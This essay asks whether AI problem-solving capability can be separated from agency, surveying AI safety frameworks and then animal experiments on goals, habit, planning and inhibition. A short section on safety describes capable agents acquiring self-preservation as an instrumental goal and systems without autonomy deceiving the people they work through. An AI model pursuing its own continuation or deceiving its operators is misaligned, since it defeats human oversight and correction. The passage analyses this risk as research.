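# Can problem-solving capability be separated from agency in AI systems?

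## What would it mean for capability and agency to come apart?

A route planner takes a starting point and a destination, searches a map for the fastest way between them, and displays the result. A person then decides whether to follow it. A driverless car can run the same search over the same map and find an equally good route, but it also acts on the result. It steers, brakes and finds another way when a street is closed, until the passenger has arrived.

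Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence depend on that difference persisting in much more capable systems. The hope is that developers could build systems that solve problems in medicine, engineering or mathematics better than any person but, like the route planner, only provide answers and leave people to act on them. Sceptics reply that past some point only a system that acts for itself, like the car, can solve the problem, or that nobody will settle for systems that only provide answers once systems that act are available.

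Problem-solving capability is how well a system finds correct or effective solutions to tasks, including new ones. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions for their effects. It comes in degrees and has several components. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. A tool AI computes and displays answers or plans, but leaves any action to people. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed this category in 2012. An oracle AI only answers questions.

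Industry uses the word "agent" more loosely. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) notes that software engineers use "agentic AI" for programs that pursue tasks with tools and some autonomy, while philosophers who write about agency are concerned with intention and with mental states that cause action. The definition above requires a system to have an aim, but not to be conscious or labelled an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the threshold where a system selects, orders and revises its behaviour in relation to something it is trying to bring about or avoid. On that account, waiting or asking for clarification can be highly agentic, so how much a system does is a poor measure of its agency.

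Psychologists distinguish problem solving from the executive functions, the processes that organise behaviour around goals. These are keeping a goal in mind, planning, inhibition (withholding a strong or practised response that would not serve the goal) and switching (changing behaviour when conditions or rewards change). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, lists problem solving and executive functions as separate faculties among ten. But it classes problem solving as a composite that "relies heavily on planning", and the steps it breaks problem solving into include setting sub-goals and executing a plan. Listing the two faculties separately does not establish whether a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. The paper proposes testing this by scoring each system on each faculty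 against a sample of adults.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict a large fixed body of data, mostly human writing. The model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The model's outputs at this stage don't change the data it receives. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces an action or an answer, which is scored, and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser, and acts on its outputs.

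### What agency consists of

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. On their account, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means having preferences about the environment, so that a system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning.

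Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to define, but their examples help. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) lacks it if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities, but has a preference if its designers give one category double weight. A pretrained language model also lacks it, though reinforcement learning on human ratings typically adds it. Even without that training, a scaffold can write a goal into the model's input at every turn, and the model then outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

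Bengio and colleagues hold that removing one component is "sufficient to eliminate agency altogether". This is close to true by definition, since they call something agentic only if it has all three. The practical difficulty is that an engineer can often reduce a component without being able to show that it is gone. They seem to accept this, since their own design for a non-agentic system, the Scientist AI, constrains two components for redundancy. Because intelligence is itself one of the three, their definition allows capability without agency but not agency without any intelligence.

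Other writers draw the boundary differently. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as simple cases of agency that imply no intelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also admits bacteria, and replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness;
- autonomy, which is starting activity without someone's prompting and, at higher levels, learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge;
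- efficacy, which is affecting the world without a person in between;
- planning;
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons.

A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. A robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, however freely it moves. Dung treats the other dimensions of agency as conceptually independent once this minimum is met, so a system can score high on any of them and low on the rest. One system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, the driverless car plausibly has more agency than the route planner. A chess engine and a bacterium are harder to rank, because the engine plans while the bacterium acts on the physical world unaided.

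Dung also distinguishes weak and strong forms of goal-directedness. In the weak form, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict or explain its behaviour. A chess program has goals in this sense, but a pocket calculator does not. In the strong form, which is what psychologists mean by the term, behaviour depends on a represented outcome and changes when the value of that outcome changes. The opposite is habit, which is learned behaviour that a situation triggers and that persists even after the outcome has lost its value. Experimenters can distinguish the two by making a reward worthless and observing whether the animal keeps working for it.

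Some of the disagreement about language models comes from using "goal" in different senses. Dung says the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction, whereas Bengio and colleagues deny that a pretrained model has goals. They could still agree about everything the model does, because accurate prediction is a standard for the model's own output, while Bengio and colleagues mean preferences over the state of the world.

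Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) gives a longer list of seven capacities: to represent the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours; to have goals and direct resources towards them; to assign expected values to behaviours; to select and start a behaviour on that basis; to plan and monitor sequences of actions; to learn from the gap between expectation and result; and to do all of this more or less without outside control. The paper also treats agents as points in a many-dimensional space. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up, both have these capacities only to a low degree. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, falls outside the usual meaning of "agent" because it only predicts.

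Their example of smart glasses falls between the planner and the car. The glasses track what the wearer does during a task and adapt each instruction accordingly, but the wearer performs every physical act. A navigation app does a simpler version of this when it detects a missed turn and recalculates the route. Leaving the acting to people therefore does not by itself keep a system low on the other capacities.

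### Why the goals matter most for safety

An instrumental goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, is one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents to acquire a goal of self-preservation in this way, even when the task their developers set looks harmless, since an agent that has been switched off can seldom finish its task. The argument applies only if the system already has some goal for the instrumental goals to serve. Dung therefore suggests that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to seek power.

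Reducing the other components gives weaker protection. Dung points out that a system without autonomy or efficacy might still cause massive harm by deceiving the people it works through, or might find ways to become more autonomous over time. Bengio and colleagues likewise count human operators among a system's affordances, even when it runs in a sealed computer environment.

A system without goals can still be misused. Someone could ask it how to build a weapon. They could also turn it into an agent by asking what would achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again.

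### Four claims behind one word

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared intelligence to physical strength. A weak person driving a forklift can outlift a champion, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the forklift together. Barak proposed that a pretrained language model is a forklift for thinking, "not an agent but rather a generic problem-solver", whose intelligence any agent can use. In the forum discussion that followed, he went further and wrote that "intelligence and agency are independent".

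Another participant replied that capability and agency are independent in the sense that a system could have a lot of one and little of the other without contradiction, but not in the sense of being uncorrelated. A third participant objected that ants and bees wage war and choose nest sites together with little individual intelligence, and that if every individual is counted, these insects dominate the sample and make the correlation negative. The reply was that rocks would outnumber everything in such a count, and since they have neither property, including them makes the correlation positive. The objector said that this also proves little, because a cluster at zero and another cluster somewhere above it will always produce a positive coefficient. The correlation therefore depends on the population chosen, and the population that matters for AI safety is the set of systems that people could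 realistically build.

So "capability and agency are separable" can mean at least four things:

1. The two are logically distinct.
2. They vary independently in existing minds.
3. A training method can produce one without the other.
4. Developers who could build agents would keep to systems without agency.

Capability and agency are logically distinct if a system could coherently have capability without agency, and AlphaFold and a pocket calculator are both examples. This claim can be false only if agency is defined in a way that ties it to capability. One side of the forum exchange defined agency as the ability to represent and act on plans, and under that definition more intelligence brings more agency more or less automatically. But even if the two are logically distinct, that doesn't show which systems are easy to build.

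Researchers in comparative cognition could test whether capability and agency vary independently in existing minds. They would have to measure problem-solving skill in many species, separately measure goal representation, inhibitory control and flexible control, and see whether they rise together. An animal that solved a hard problem out of habit would be evidence for independence, while a tight correlation would be evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence about machines. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence had to evolve together with the agency that sustained it, since even the earliest agents had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce. If so, evolution would never have produced a pure problem-solver, and capability and agency would go together in animals whether or not the link is necessary.

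Evidence about training has to come from machines. Researchers could train a model on prediction alone, measure how hard a problem it can solve, and test whether its outputs shift with the value of the outcomes they would cause. If they did, the model would have acquired implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. Barak argues for separability on the basis of computing power. He estimates that in a stock-trading agent built on the language model GPT-4, the non-agentic predictor would account for 99.9% of the computational resources. That figure is rough and applies to the models of 2023. A more important problem is that the predictor's share of computation doesn't measure its share of ability, because a small amount of reinforcement learning might supply exactly the ability that hard problems need.

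Chai and Railton take nearly the opposite view. They argue that agency in AI systems is "a core element of how they can become more intelligent", because acting tests a system's expectations against what happens. Their main machine example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. AlphaZero supports their view for board games, where every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw and the system can play as many games as it needs. But AlphaFold, which they list among systems that are not agents, suggests that acting is perhaps not the only route to capability.

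Any claim about training also has to specify whether it concerns the model alone or the whole system. A pretrained model might lack goals while the product built around it has them. Barak grants that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a suitable prompt can turn the predictor into an agent. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, with their tools and instructions, arguing that the bare model is becoming harder to isolate and less representative of what people use.

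Whether developers would choose to build non-agentic systems depends on economics and politics, and no experiment on a model can settle it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, grants that AI "may not strictly require an agentic formulation to achieve superhuman performance", but still expects the most consequential systems to be fully autonomous agents because of the pressure to reduce human oversight. Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi illustrates this pressure. The taxi would be useless to a passenger who had to specify every manoeuvre, and it must avoid a collision before it could consult anyone. Barak, despite the forklift analogy, does not claim that tool AIs alone could bring the same economic benefits as agents.

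*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines two of the claims when it explains why tools tend to turn into agents. One reason it gives is that complex real-world tasks require autonomous optimisation under uncertainty. If true, this limits what any training method could achieve without agency. The other reason is that economic incentives favour systems that need less supervision. Those incentives depend on what buyers will pay for, which governments can influence. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safer way to obtain many of the same benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on rules.

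## Can an animal solve a hard problem without representing a goal?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. As long as the food keeps coming, the two cases look the same, so success at a task doesn't show whether the animal represents a goal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points to a way to tell whether an animal represents a goal. A goal combines flexibly with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever to get food should change its behaviour when it learns something new about the food, even if nothing about the lever has changed.

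### The devaluation test

Outcome devaluation makes use of this difference. The experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenter trains a hungry animal to press a lever for a particular food.
2. The experimenter makes that food worthless, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by following the food with an injection that causes nausea.
3. The animal returns to the lever, but pressing no longer produces anything.
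4. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of animals for which the food has kept its value.

Experimenters must withhold the food in the third step. If pressing delivered the spoiled food, the animal could learn from the unpleasant result to press less, and even a habit would weaken. Without the food, the animal can use only what it already knows, namely that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

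Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. When tested without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the other group, so their pressing depended on a memory of what it had produced. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a difference in how sick the rats had felt cannot explain the result.

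However, Adams found that rats trained far beyond mastery kept working for the devalued food (recounted in Smith and Graybiel, 2014, *Investigating habits*). Habits can also form without long training if a press earns food only after a varying interval, because the animal then experiences a weaker link between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, reproduced the contrast in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the final stage of training, which lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, drinks became available at varying intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before each test, the mice drank freely for 45 minutes. They had the flavour they had worked for on one day and the other flavour on another, to control for general fullness. The mice with less training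 pressed clearly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after the other, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much in either case.

The researchers then reversed the rule. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more the next day. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habit, overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again. So overtraining probably had not destroyed their ability to act on the value of the outcome. Smith and Graybiel also doubt that habits are simple reflexes, since their experiments suggest that brain circuits monitor a habit while the animal performs it.

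Contingency degradation breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food, without making the food less attractive. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* defines contingency as the relation between the probability of a reward when the subject responds and the probability when it does not. If a reward comes in 60% of the seconds with a press and never otherwise, pressing makes a reward more likely. If it comes in 60% of seconds either way, an animal that wants the food has no reason to press.

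The mice in *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* received food at random times, whether or not they pressed the lever. After eight days they pressed less than on the first day but visited the food tray as often, so they evidently still wanted the food. But eight days is long enough for trial and error to reduce useless pressing, so the decline is weaker evidence of a represented goal than a drop in pressing during a devaluation test. A comparison group that still earns pellets by pressing, as in *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, can rule out a general loss of interest in the lever, but not gradual learning.

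### Actions that look like habits

Continued pressing is evidence of habit only if the reward has really lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, studied this problem in 107 students, who pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. Some trained for one day, others for three. The researchers then announced that one of the two pictures would now cost money, and asked the students how pleasant they found each picture.

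The length of training made no difference. Most students cut back on the key that now lost them money. Judging by their ratings, those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. The researchers found a similar relationship when they reanalysed two earlier experiments in which participants had eaten one of two snacks until they were full. Someone who keeps earning that snack because they still like it or want to save it for later is pursuing a goal, but the standard test counts this as habit.

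Weak devaluation is a less likely explanation for the mouse results. Manusky and colleagues checked in separate animals that mice could tell the flavours apart and preferred the one they had not just drunk. The overtrained mice also kept pressing when the rule was reversed so that every press delayed a drink, a test that did not depend on devaluation.

### How reward can build a sequence

Pressing a lever is a single act, but behaviour that looks planned usually takes several steps, and only the last brings a reward. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) argue in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* that simple learning can produce such sequences too. Their model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly precedes a reward. For example, a dog that has often heard a click before getting food will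 work just to hear the click. Enquist and his colleagues call the model chaining because conditioned reinforcement can link single behaviours together.

In the model, an animal in state S performs behaviour B and enters a new state S′. The animal stores a value v(S→B) for performing B in S and a conditioned value w(S) for being in S. Each state also has a fixed inborn value u(S), which is positive for food and negative for pain.

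The first equation gives the probability that the animal chooses B:

Pr(S→B) = exp[β v(S→B)] / Σ exp[β v(S→B′)]

The sum runs over every behaviour B′ available in S. Behaviours with higher stored values are more likely, and β sets how strongly the values affect the choice. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random. If β is very large, it almost always picks the behaviour with the highest value, so it explores very little.

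The second equation changes the value of the behaviour in light of what followed:

Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

The third does the same for the conditioned value of the state in which the animal started:

Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "change in", and α is the learning rate (the full model allows a different rate in each equation). Both equations move a stored value part of the way towards the total value of the next state. Without the term w(S′), the second equation is the classic Rescorla–Wagner learning rule, which can reinforce a behaviour only if it leads directly to a reward.

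Suppose an animal has to take a tool and then use it on an apparatus that holds food. The food has an inborn value of 1, everything else starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the animal makes both moves on every trial. On the first trial, taking the tool leads to the apparatus, which has no value yet, so the value of taking the tool stays at 0. Using the tool leads to food, so the value of using it rises by 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. The apparatus also acquires a conditioned value of 0.5. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus with a value of 0.5, so the value of taking the tool rises by 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25.

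| After trial | Value of taking the tool | Value of using the tool | Conditioned value of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

With more trials, all three values approach 1, and the animal learns to take the tool readily. But the model stores only a number for that act. It doesn't represent food as the result of taking the tool, or record what produced the number.

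If an experimenter spoils the food somewhere else after the second trial, the food's inborn value falls from 1 to −1. The stored values stay at 0.25 and 0.75, because the equations change a value only when the animal acts and experiences what follows. If the animal is then tested without food, the value of taking the tool at first rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because the apparatus still has its conditioned value of 0.75. Using the tool brings nothing, so the value of using it falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The same changes would occur in an animal whose food had not been spoiled, so the model predicts no difference between the two groups in a test without food.

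If the spoiled food does arrive, the value of using the tool drops at once to −0.125. The value of taking the tool falls only on the next trial, when the animal meets the apparatus again and no longer finds it appealing. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats also depended on direct experience. They had learned which lever went with which signal, and in a test without food they pressed the correct levers just as much after the food had become nauseating. They pressed less when pressing delivered that food.

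These equations alone cannot explain the drop that Adams and Dickinson observed in a test without food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes a goal-directed system that stores the outcome of each act and the value of each outcome, and computes the value of an act when it has to choose. Such a system can change its behavior as soon as the food loses its value, but the computation takes time.

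In their model, an animal deliberates only if better information is worth more than the reward it could collect in the meantime. Practice makes the stored values more certain, so deliberation becomes less useful and habit takes over. This also explains why animals with two equally good options stay sensitive to the outcome even after long training. Their estimates for the two options overlap, so working out which is better is still worthwhile.

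Rats can represent the outcome of a sequence of acts as well as of a single act. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar water. They then made some rats ill soon after drinking sugar water and others ill only hours after. In a test without sugar water, the rats that had become ill soon after drinking performed the second act less than the others did, but they performed the first act just as often.

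In a second experiment, some of the rats tasted the sugar water again in a box without the lever or the chain before the test. These rats performed the first act less than rats that had tasted only plain water. They could not have learned this from the results of pulling or pressing, and the chaining equations do not predict it either, so at least some two-step sequences in rats depend on a represented outcome. Without the second taste, a researcher might have mistaken the first act for a habit.

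### Planning in apes and ravens

Two well-known experiments seem to show animals planning hours ahead. In 2006, Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tube or a hook. They then blocked access to the reward and let each ape choose among the working tool and three useless objects before it went to another room. When the ape returned 1 or 14 hours later, it could use the tool if it had chosen correctly.

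In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar choice. The useful object was either a stone that released food from an apparatus or a bottle cap that the ravens could trade to a person for food. The longest delay before they could use it was 17 hours. In some trials the ravens could also choose a small piece of food right away, so they had to pass it up to get a better reward later with the stone or the cap.

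Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, ran both experiments on simulated animals that learned by the chaining equations, with 500 animals per simulation. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance, and the ravens did better than the apes, as the real ones had. The simulated ravens had more practice, including 35 rewarded exchanges of the bottle cap, and had already learned that the other objects were useless. They also passed up the small piece of food, because repeated success had given the stone and the bottle cap higher stored values. When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement from the model, the simulated animals no longer learned to prefer the useful objects and increasingly took the small reward.

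The delays made little difference because stored values do not fade in the model. A simulated ape takes a tool in the evening because taking tools has become valuable, without having to think about the morning.

Lind had to make several assumptions to run the simulations. The simulated animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. They started with equal values for every object, although the real animals had long histories with objects and people. The raven study did not report how often the birds had handled the useless objects, so Lind assumed five unrewarded experiences. Nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred the better food to the small piece, so Lind made it three times as valuable. Given these assumptions, a good match between the simulations and the real animals shows only that chaining could have produced the behaviour. Lind likewise concludes only that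 these studies cannot rule out associative learning.

The match was also imperfect. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones. The fit was worst for the experiment Mulcahy and Call had used to try to rule out conditioning, in which an ape that came back with the hook got the reward without having to use it. If apes merely learn that bringing the tool is rewarded, they should bring it here too, but they did so in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Lind replies that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would narrow the gap, and that the connection between tool and reward was less clear to the apes. The mismatch is evidence for planning, but weak evidence because so few animals took part.

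Osvath and Kabadayi had answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about "futures outside one's current sensory scope", in domains where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that chaining can satisfy this definition. If so, the simulated ravens also plan, even though they cannot imagine different futures and compare them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "planning" refers to what an animal's behavior achieves or to the process that produces the behavior.

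An experimenter could test whether ravens are planning for a particular food by spoiling it before they choose and then withholding it. Ravens that were planning for that food should lose interest in the stone at once, while ravens that relied on stored values would keep choosing it. Lind also recommends testing without rewards, because animals that earn rewards during a test keep learning from them.

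### Solving a new sequence

The apes and ravens had practised the useful behaviour before their tests. A new sequence is much harder to learn by chaining, because the animal first has to reach the reward by chance. Enquist and colleagues consider a task with l steps, where each step requires the right choice from m behaviours and any mistake sends the animal back to the start. Learning it takes at least m^l attempts, which is 10,000 for four steps and ten behaviours.

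Favourable circumstances can greatly reduce the number of attempts an animal needs. Animal trainers sometimes teach the last step first, so that reaching it becomes rewarding and can reinforce the step before. The number of attempts then grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Inborn tendencies also help. A young squirrel with a nut mostly rotates it, bites it and pries at it instead of trying everything it can do. But if an animal solved a long new sequence straight away, without such help, chaining would be a poor explanation.

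Pigeons can appear to solve a hard problem without representing a goal. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) recounts an experiment in which Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box to a green spot on the floor and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a picture of a banana above it. When the experimenters then put the box away from the banana and removed the green spot, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the skills never solved the problem.

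The pigeons' performance closely resembled that of the chimpanzees that stacked boxes to reach food in Köhler's experiments. But it depended on earlier training in each part, which suggests that the birds joined two learned behaviours without needing any general insight into boxes and heights. The chaining equations don't fully explain the performance, because no earlier push had ended under the banana. The pigeons must have extended what they had learned about the green spot to the banana. The experiment doesn't establish whether they represented the finished arrangement when they began to push.

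Wimpenny and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, on a longer sequence. In the hardest condition, the crow had to use a short stick to fetch a longer one, use that to fetch the longest, and use the longest to reach food in a tube. One crow, Betty, succeeded in all three of her trials. No one had previously seen a non-human animal use three tools in sequence without specific training.

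Experience with the parts of the task mattered here too. Three of the crows had practised pulling tools out of tubes with their beaks, and all three used one tool to get another on their first trials of the sequential tasks. Three others had seen only empty tubes. In their first 20 trials each, some of which did not require a second tool, these birds used one tool to get another in only four trials between them, and they never reached the food when that took more than one tool. However, one of them began to succeed after further trials, so the practice helped but was not necessary.

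The crows' choices give mixed evidence of a represented goal. When one crow, Pierre, failed to extract a tool with the stick provided, he twice left the room and came back with his own twig, which he used to get the longest tool and then the food. In a second experiment with a more open apparatus, the crows were more likely to go for a tool first when the food was farther away.

But the crows were poor at choosing which tool to fetch. In the first experiment, when they needed the longest tool to get the food and could reach that tool with the short stick, they used the right tool first in 5 of 10 trials. When they needed three tools, they did so in only 2 of 10. When the researchers left the food tube empty, a crow called Uék still fetched tools in every trial. Wimpenny and colleagues concluded that the birds seemed to know when to get another tool but not which one, and found no firm evidence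 of planning. They did not rule out that crows can plan, partly because reflections on the tubes may have made the tools hard to compare.

### When a represented goal makes a difference

An animal that doesn't plan may do as well as one that does. Enquist and colleagues show that, with enough experience of a stable environment, an animal's stored values come close to the total future reward expected from each behaviour. Chaining then leads to nearly the best available strategy. A raven that leaves a small piece of food and takes a stone gets the better meal whether or not it has imagined that meal. It can also decide faster by relying on stored values than by planning.

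Chaining works less well when something changes, because on a new task it needs either a great many attempts or help from earlier training and inborn tendencies. A represented goal lets an animal use what it already knows in a situation where it has never earned a reward.

Even if the raven doesn't represent a goal, attributing the goal of getting food to it helps to predict what it will do, because reward has strengthened each step according to what it led to. That is enough for Dung's weak form of goal-directedness. But without the strong form, the raven would keep collecting stones for food it no longer wanted, and would stop only after the stones had repeatedly failed to bring anything it wanted.

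## Do inhibition and flexible control rise with problem-solving skill across species?

Planning is hard to demonstrate in animals because stored values can lead them to the same choices. Inhibition and switching are easier to measure, since a researcher needs only some food and a simple apparatus and can give much the same test to a sparrow, a dog and a chimpanzee. If these executive functions are tied to problem-solving skill, the species that solve the most problems should also be the best at inhibition and switching. If they vary independently, some species should be good at solving problems but poor at inhibition and switching, or the reverse.

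### Five tests

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of test:

- In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal fails a trial if it touches the front of the tube, where it can see the food, before going round to an end.
- In the A-not-B task, the experimenter repeatedly hides food in container A, then moves it to container B while the animal watches. The typical error is to search in A.
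- In a delayed-reward task, the animal can have a small or poor reward now, or a better one if it waits.
- In reversal learning, the animal learns which of two colours or objects goes with food. The experimenter then switches the food to the other one and counts how long the animal takes to follow.
- In an extractive-foraging puzzle, the animal has to get past an obstacle, such as a lid, without anyone having taught it how.

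The cylinder, A-not-B and delayed-reward tasks are meant to measure inhibitory control. Reversal learning measures flexible control, but it also requires inhibition because the animal has to stop choosing the previously rewarded colour. The puzzles serve as a proxy for problem-solving capability. None of these tests shows whether an animal represents the food as a goal. Testing that would require something like outcome devaluation.

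Many researchers have used "self-control" for all the inhibition tests. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that the term should cover only cases where an animal accepts a delay or extra effort to get the better of two rewards. A bird at a transparent cylinder doesn't face that choice, because there is only one piece of food and pecking at the plastic gains it nothing.

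### Puzzles and restraint in 15 bird species

In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) tested 203 passerines, or perching birds, from 15 species. They caught 178 of them, from 13 species including blue jays and starlings, around a field station in New York State. The rest were captive-bred zebra finches and canaries. They tested 12 to 19 birds of each species.

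Testing took six days, and the birds fasted overnight before each one. The four puzzles were to pull a cork out of a flask, flip a flat lid, pierce a sheet of foil, and pull a stick to slide a food container into reach. Each bird had ten trials of up to five minutes at each puzzle, and scored 11 if it never succeeded. Between 80 and 139 of the 203 birds solved each puzzle, and at least 88% of those solved it again when given a second chance, so luck played little part. Because species that did well on one puzzle also did well on the others, the researchers averaged the four scores.

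In the cylinder task, a bird's score was the number of trials it needed before it got the food seven times in a row without touching the tube. Colour learning and reversal learning were scored the same way.

The researchers compared these scores with brain size and with a database of published reports of birds doing something new in the wild. A report counts as a technical innovation if the bird used a new foraging technique, and as a food innovation if it only ate something new. Well-studied species have more reports, so the researchers corrected for the number of articles on each species.

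Species that solved the puzzles in fewer trials had more recorded technical innovations and larger brains, in absolute terms and relative to body size. Scores on the other three tests were not associated with any of these measures. The table gives the slopes from Audet and colleagues' models, with 95% intervals. Scores are logarithms of the number of trials, so a negative slope means more innovative or larger-brained species performed better.

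| Test | Technical innovation | Absolute brain size | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.05) | −0.59 (−1.02 to −0.17) | −0.67 (−1.19 to −0.15) |
| Colour learning | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.08) | −0.11 (−0.38 to 0.16) | −0.05 (−0.37 to 0.27) |
| Reversal learning | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) | −0.28 (−0.62 to 0.07) | −0.22 (−0.66 to 0.21) |
| Cylinder | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.18) | 0.27 (−0.10 to 0.66) | −0.01 (−0.49 to 0.48) |

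Innovation rates are also on a logarithmic scale. If both scales use the same base, a species with twice as many technical innovations as expected needed about 13% fewer trials on the puzzles, with an interval of 3% to 22%. Food innovations had no clear relationship with any of the tests.

Species that solved the puzzles quickly were no better at the cylinder, colour-learning or reversal tests. Performance was correlated only between colour learning and reversal learning, both across species and among individual birds.

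One explanation is that some traits help with one test and hurt with another. Persistence helps a bird open a difficult lid, but after a reversal it keeps the bird choosing the colour that is no longer rewarded. The data on shyness fit this explanation, since birds that were slow to feed after a person disturbed them did worse at the puzzles but better at reversal and the cylinder test. Audet and colleagues suggest that innovation depends more on trying many different movements than on restraint or learning new cues. If so, a species could become good at puzzles without becoming better at inhibition.

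But the case for independence is weaker than the list of null results suggests, because the intervals are wide. For relative brain size, the interval for the cylinder task reaches −0.49 and the one for the reversal task reaches −0.66, and both overlap heavily with the interval for the puzzles. The data therefore show a detectable link between brain size and puzzle solving, but don't establish that brain size matters more for puzzles than for inhibition.

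The comparison also favoured the puzzles, because an average of four tasks contains less noise than a single task. Colour learning and reversal learning did correlate, so the single-task scores were not all noise, but those two tasks shared an apparatus and a scoring rule. The cylinder score also mixes inhibition with learning, because a bird that first pecks at the transparent tube can still score well if it soon learns to stop.

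The puzzles were also short, and most required a single kind of movement, unlike the three-tool sequence that the crow Betty completed. Restraint could matter more in a task where the obvious move spoils a later step, even if it adds little when a bird has to remove a lid.

### Brain size and inhibition across 36 species

A larger study, *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014), compared 567 animals of 36 species on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. Species with larger absolute brain size did better, and the great apes did best. According to Audet and colleagues, inhibition was also correlated with the rate of innovation among the 23 primate species, a link that was missing in the passerines.

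Both results could be true if inhibition contributes to innovation in primates but not in small birds. To innovate, a primate often has to handle objects in several steps or avoid a dominant animal, and either might require restraint. But the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this explanation is right. For example, MacLean and colleagues took the innovation rates from published reports rather than giving their animals puzzles.

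The link between brain size and performance also has obvious exceptions. The five Asian elephants in the study scored zero, although an elephant's brain is far larger than an ape's. Coyotes chose correctly in 95% of cylinder trials, while grey wolves, whose brains are 50% larger, did so in 77%.

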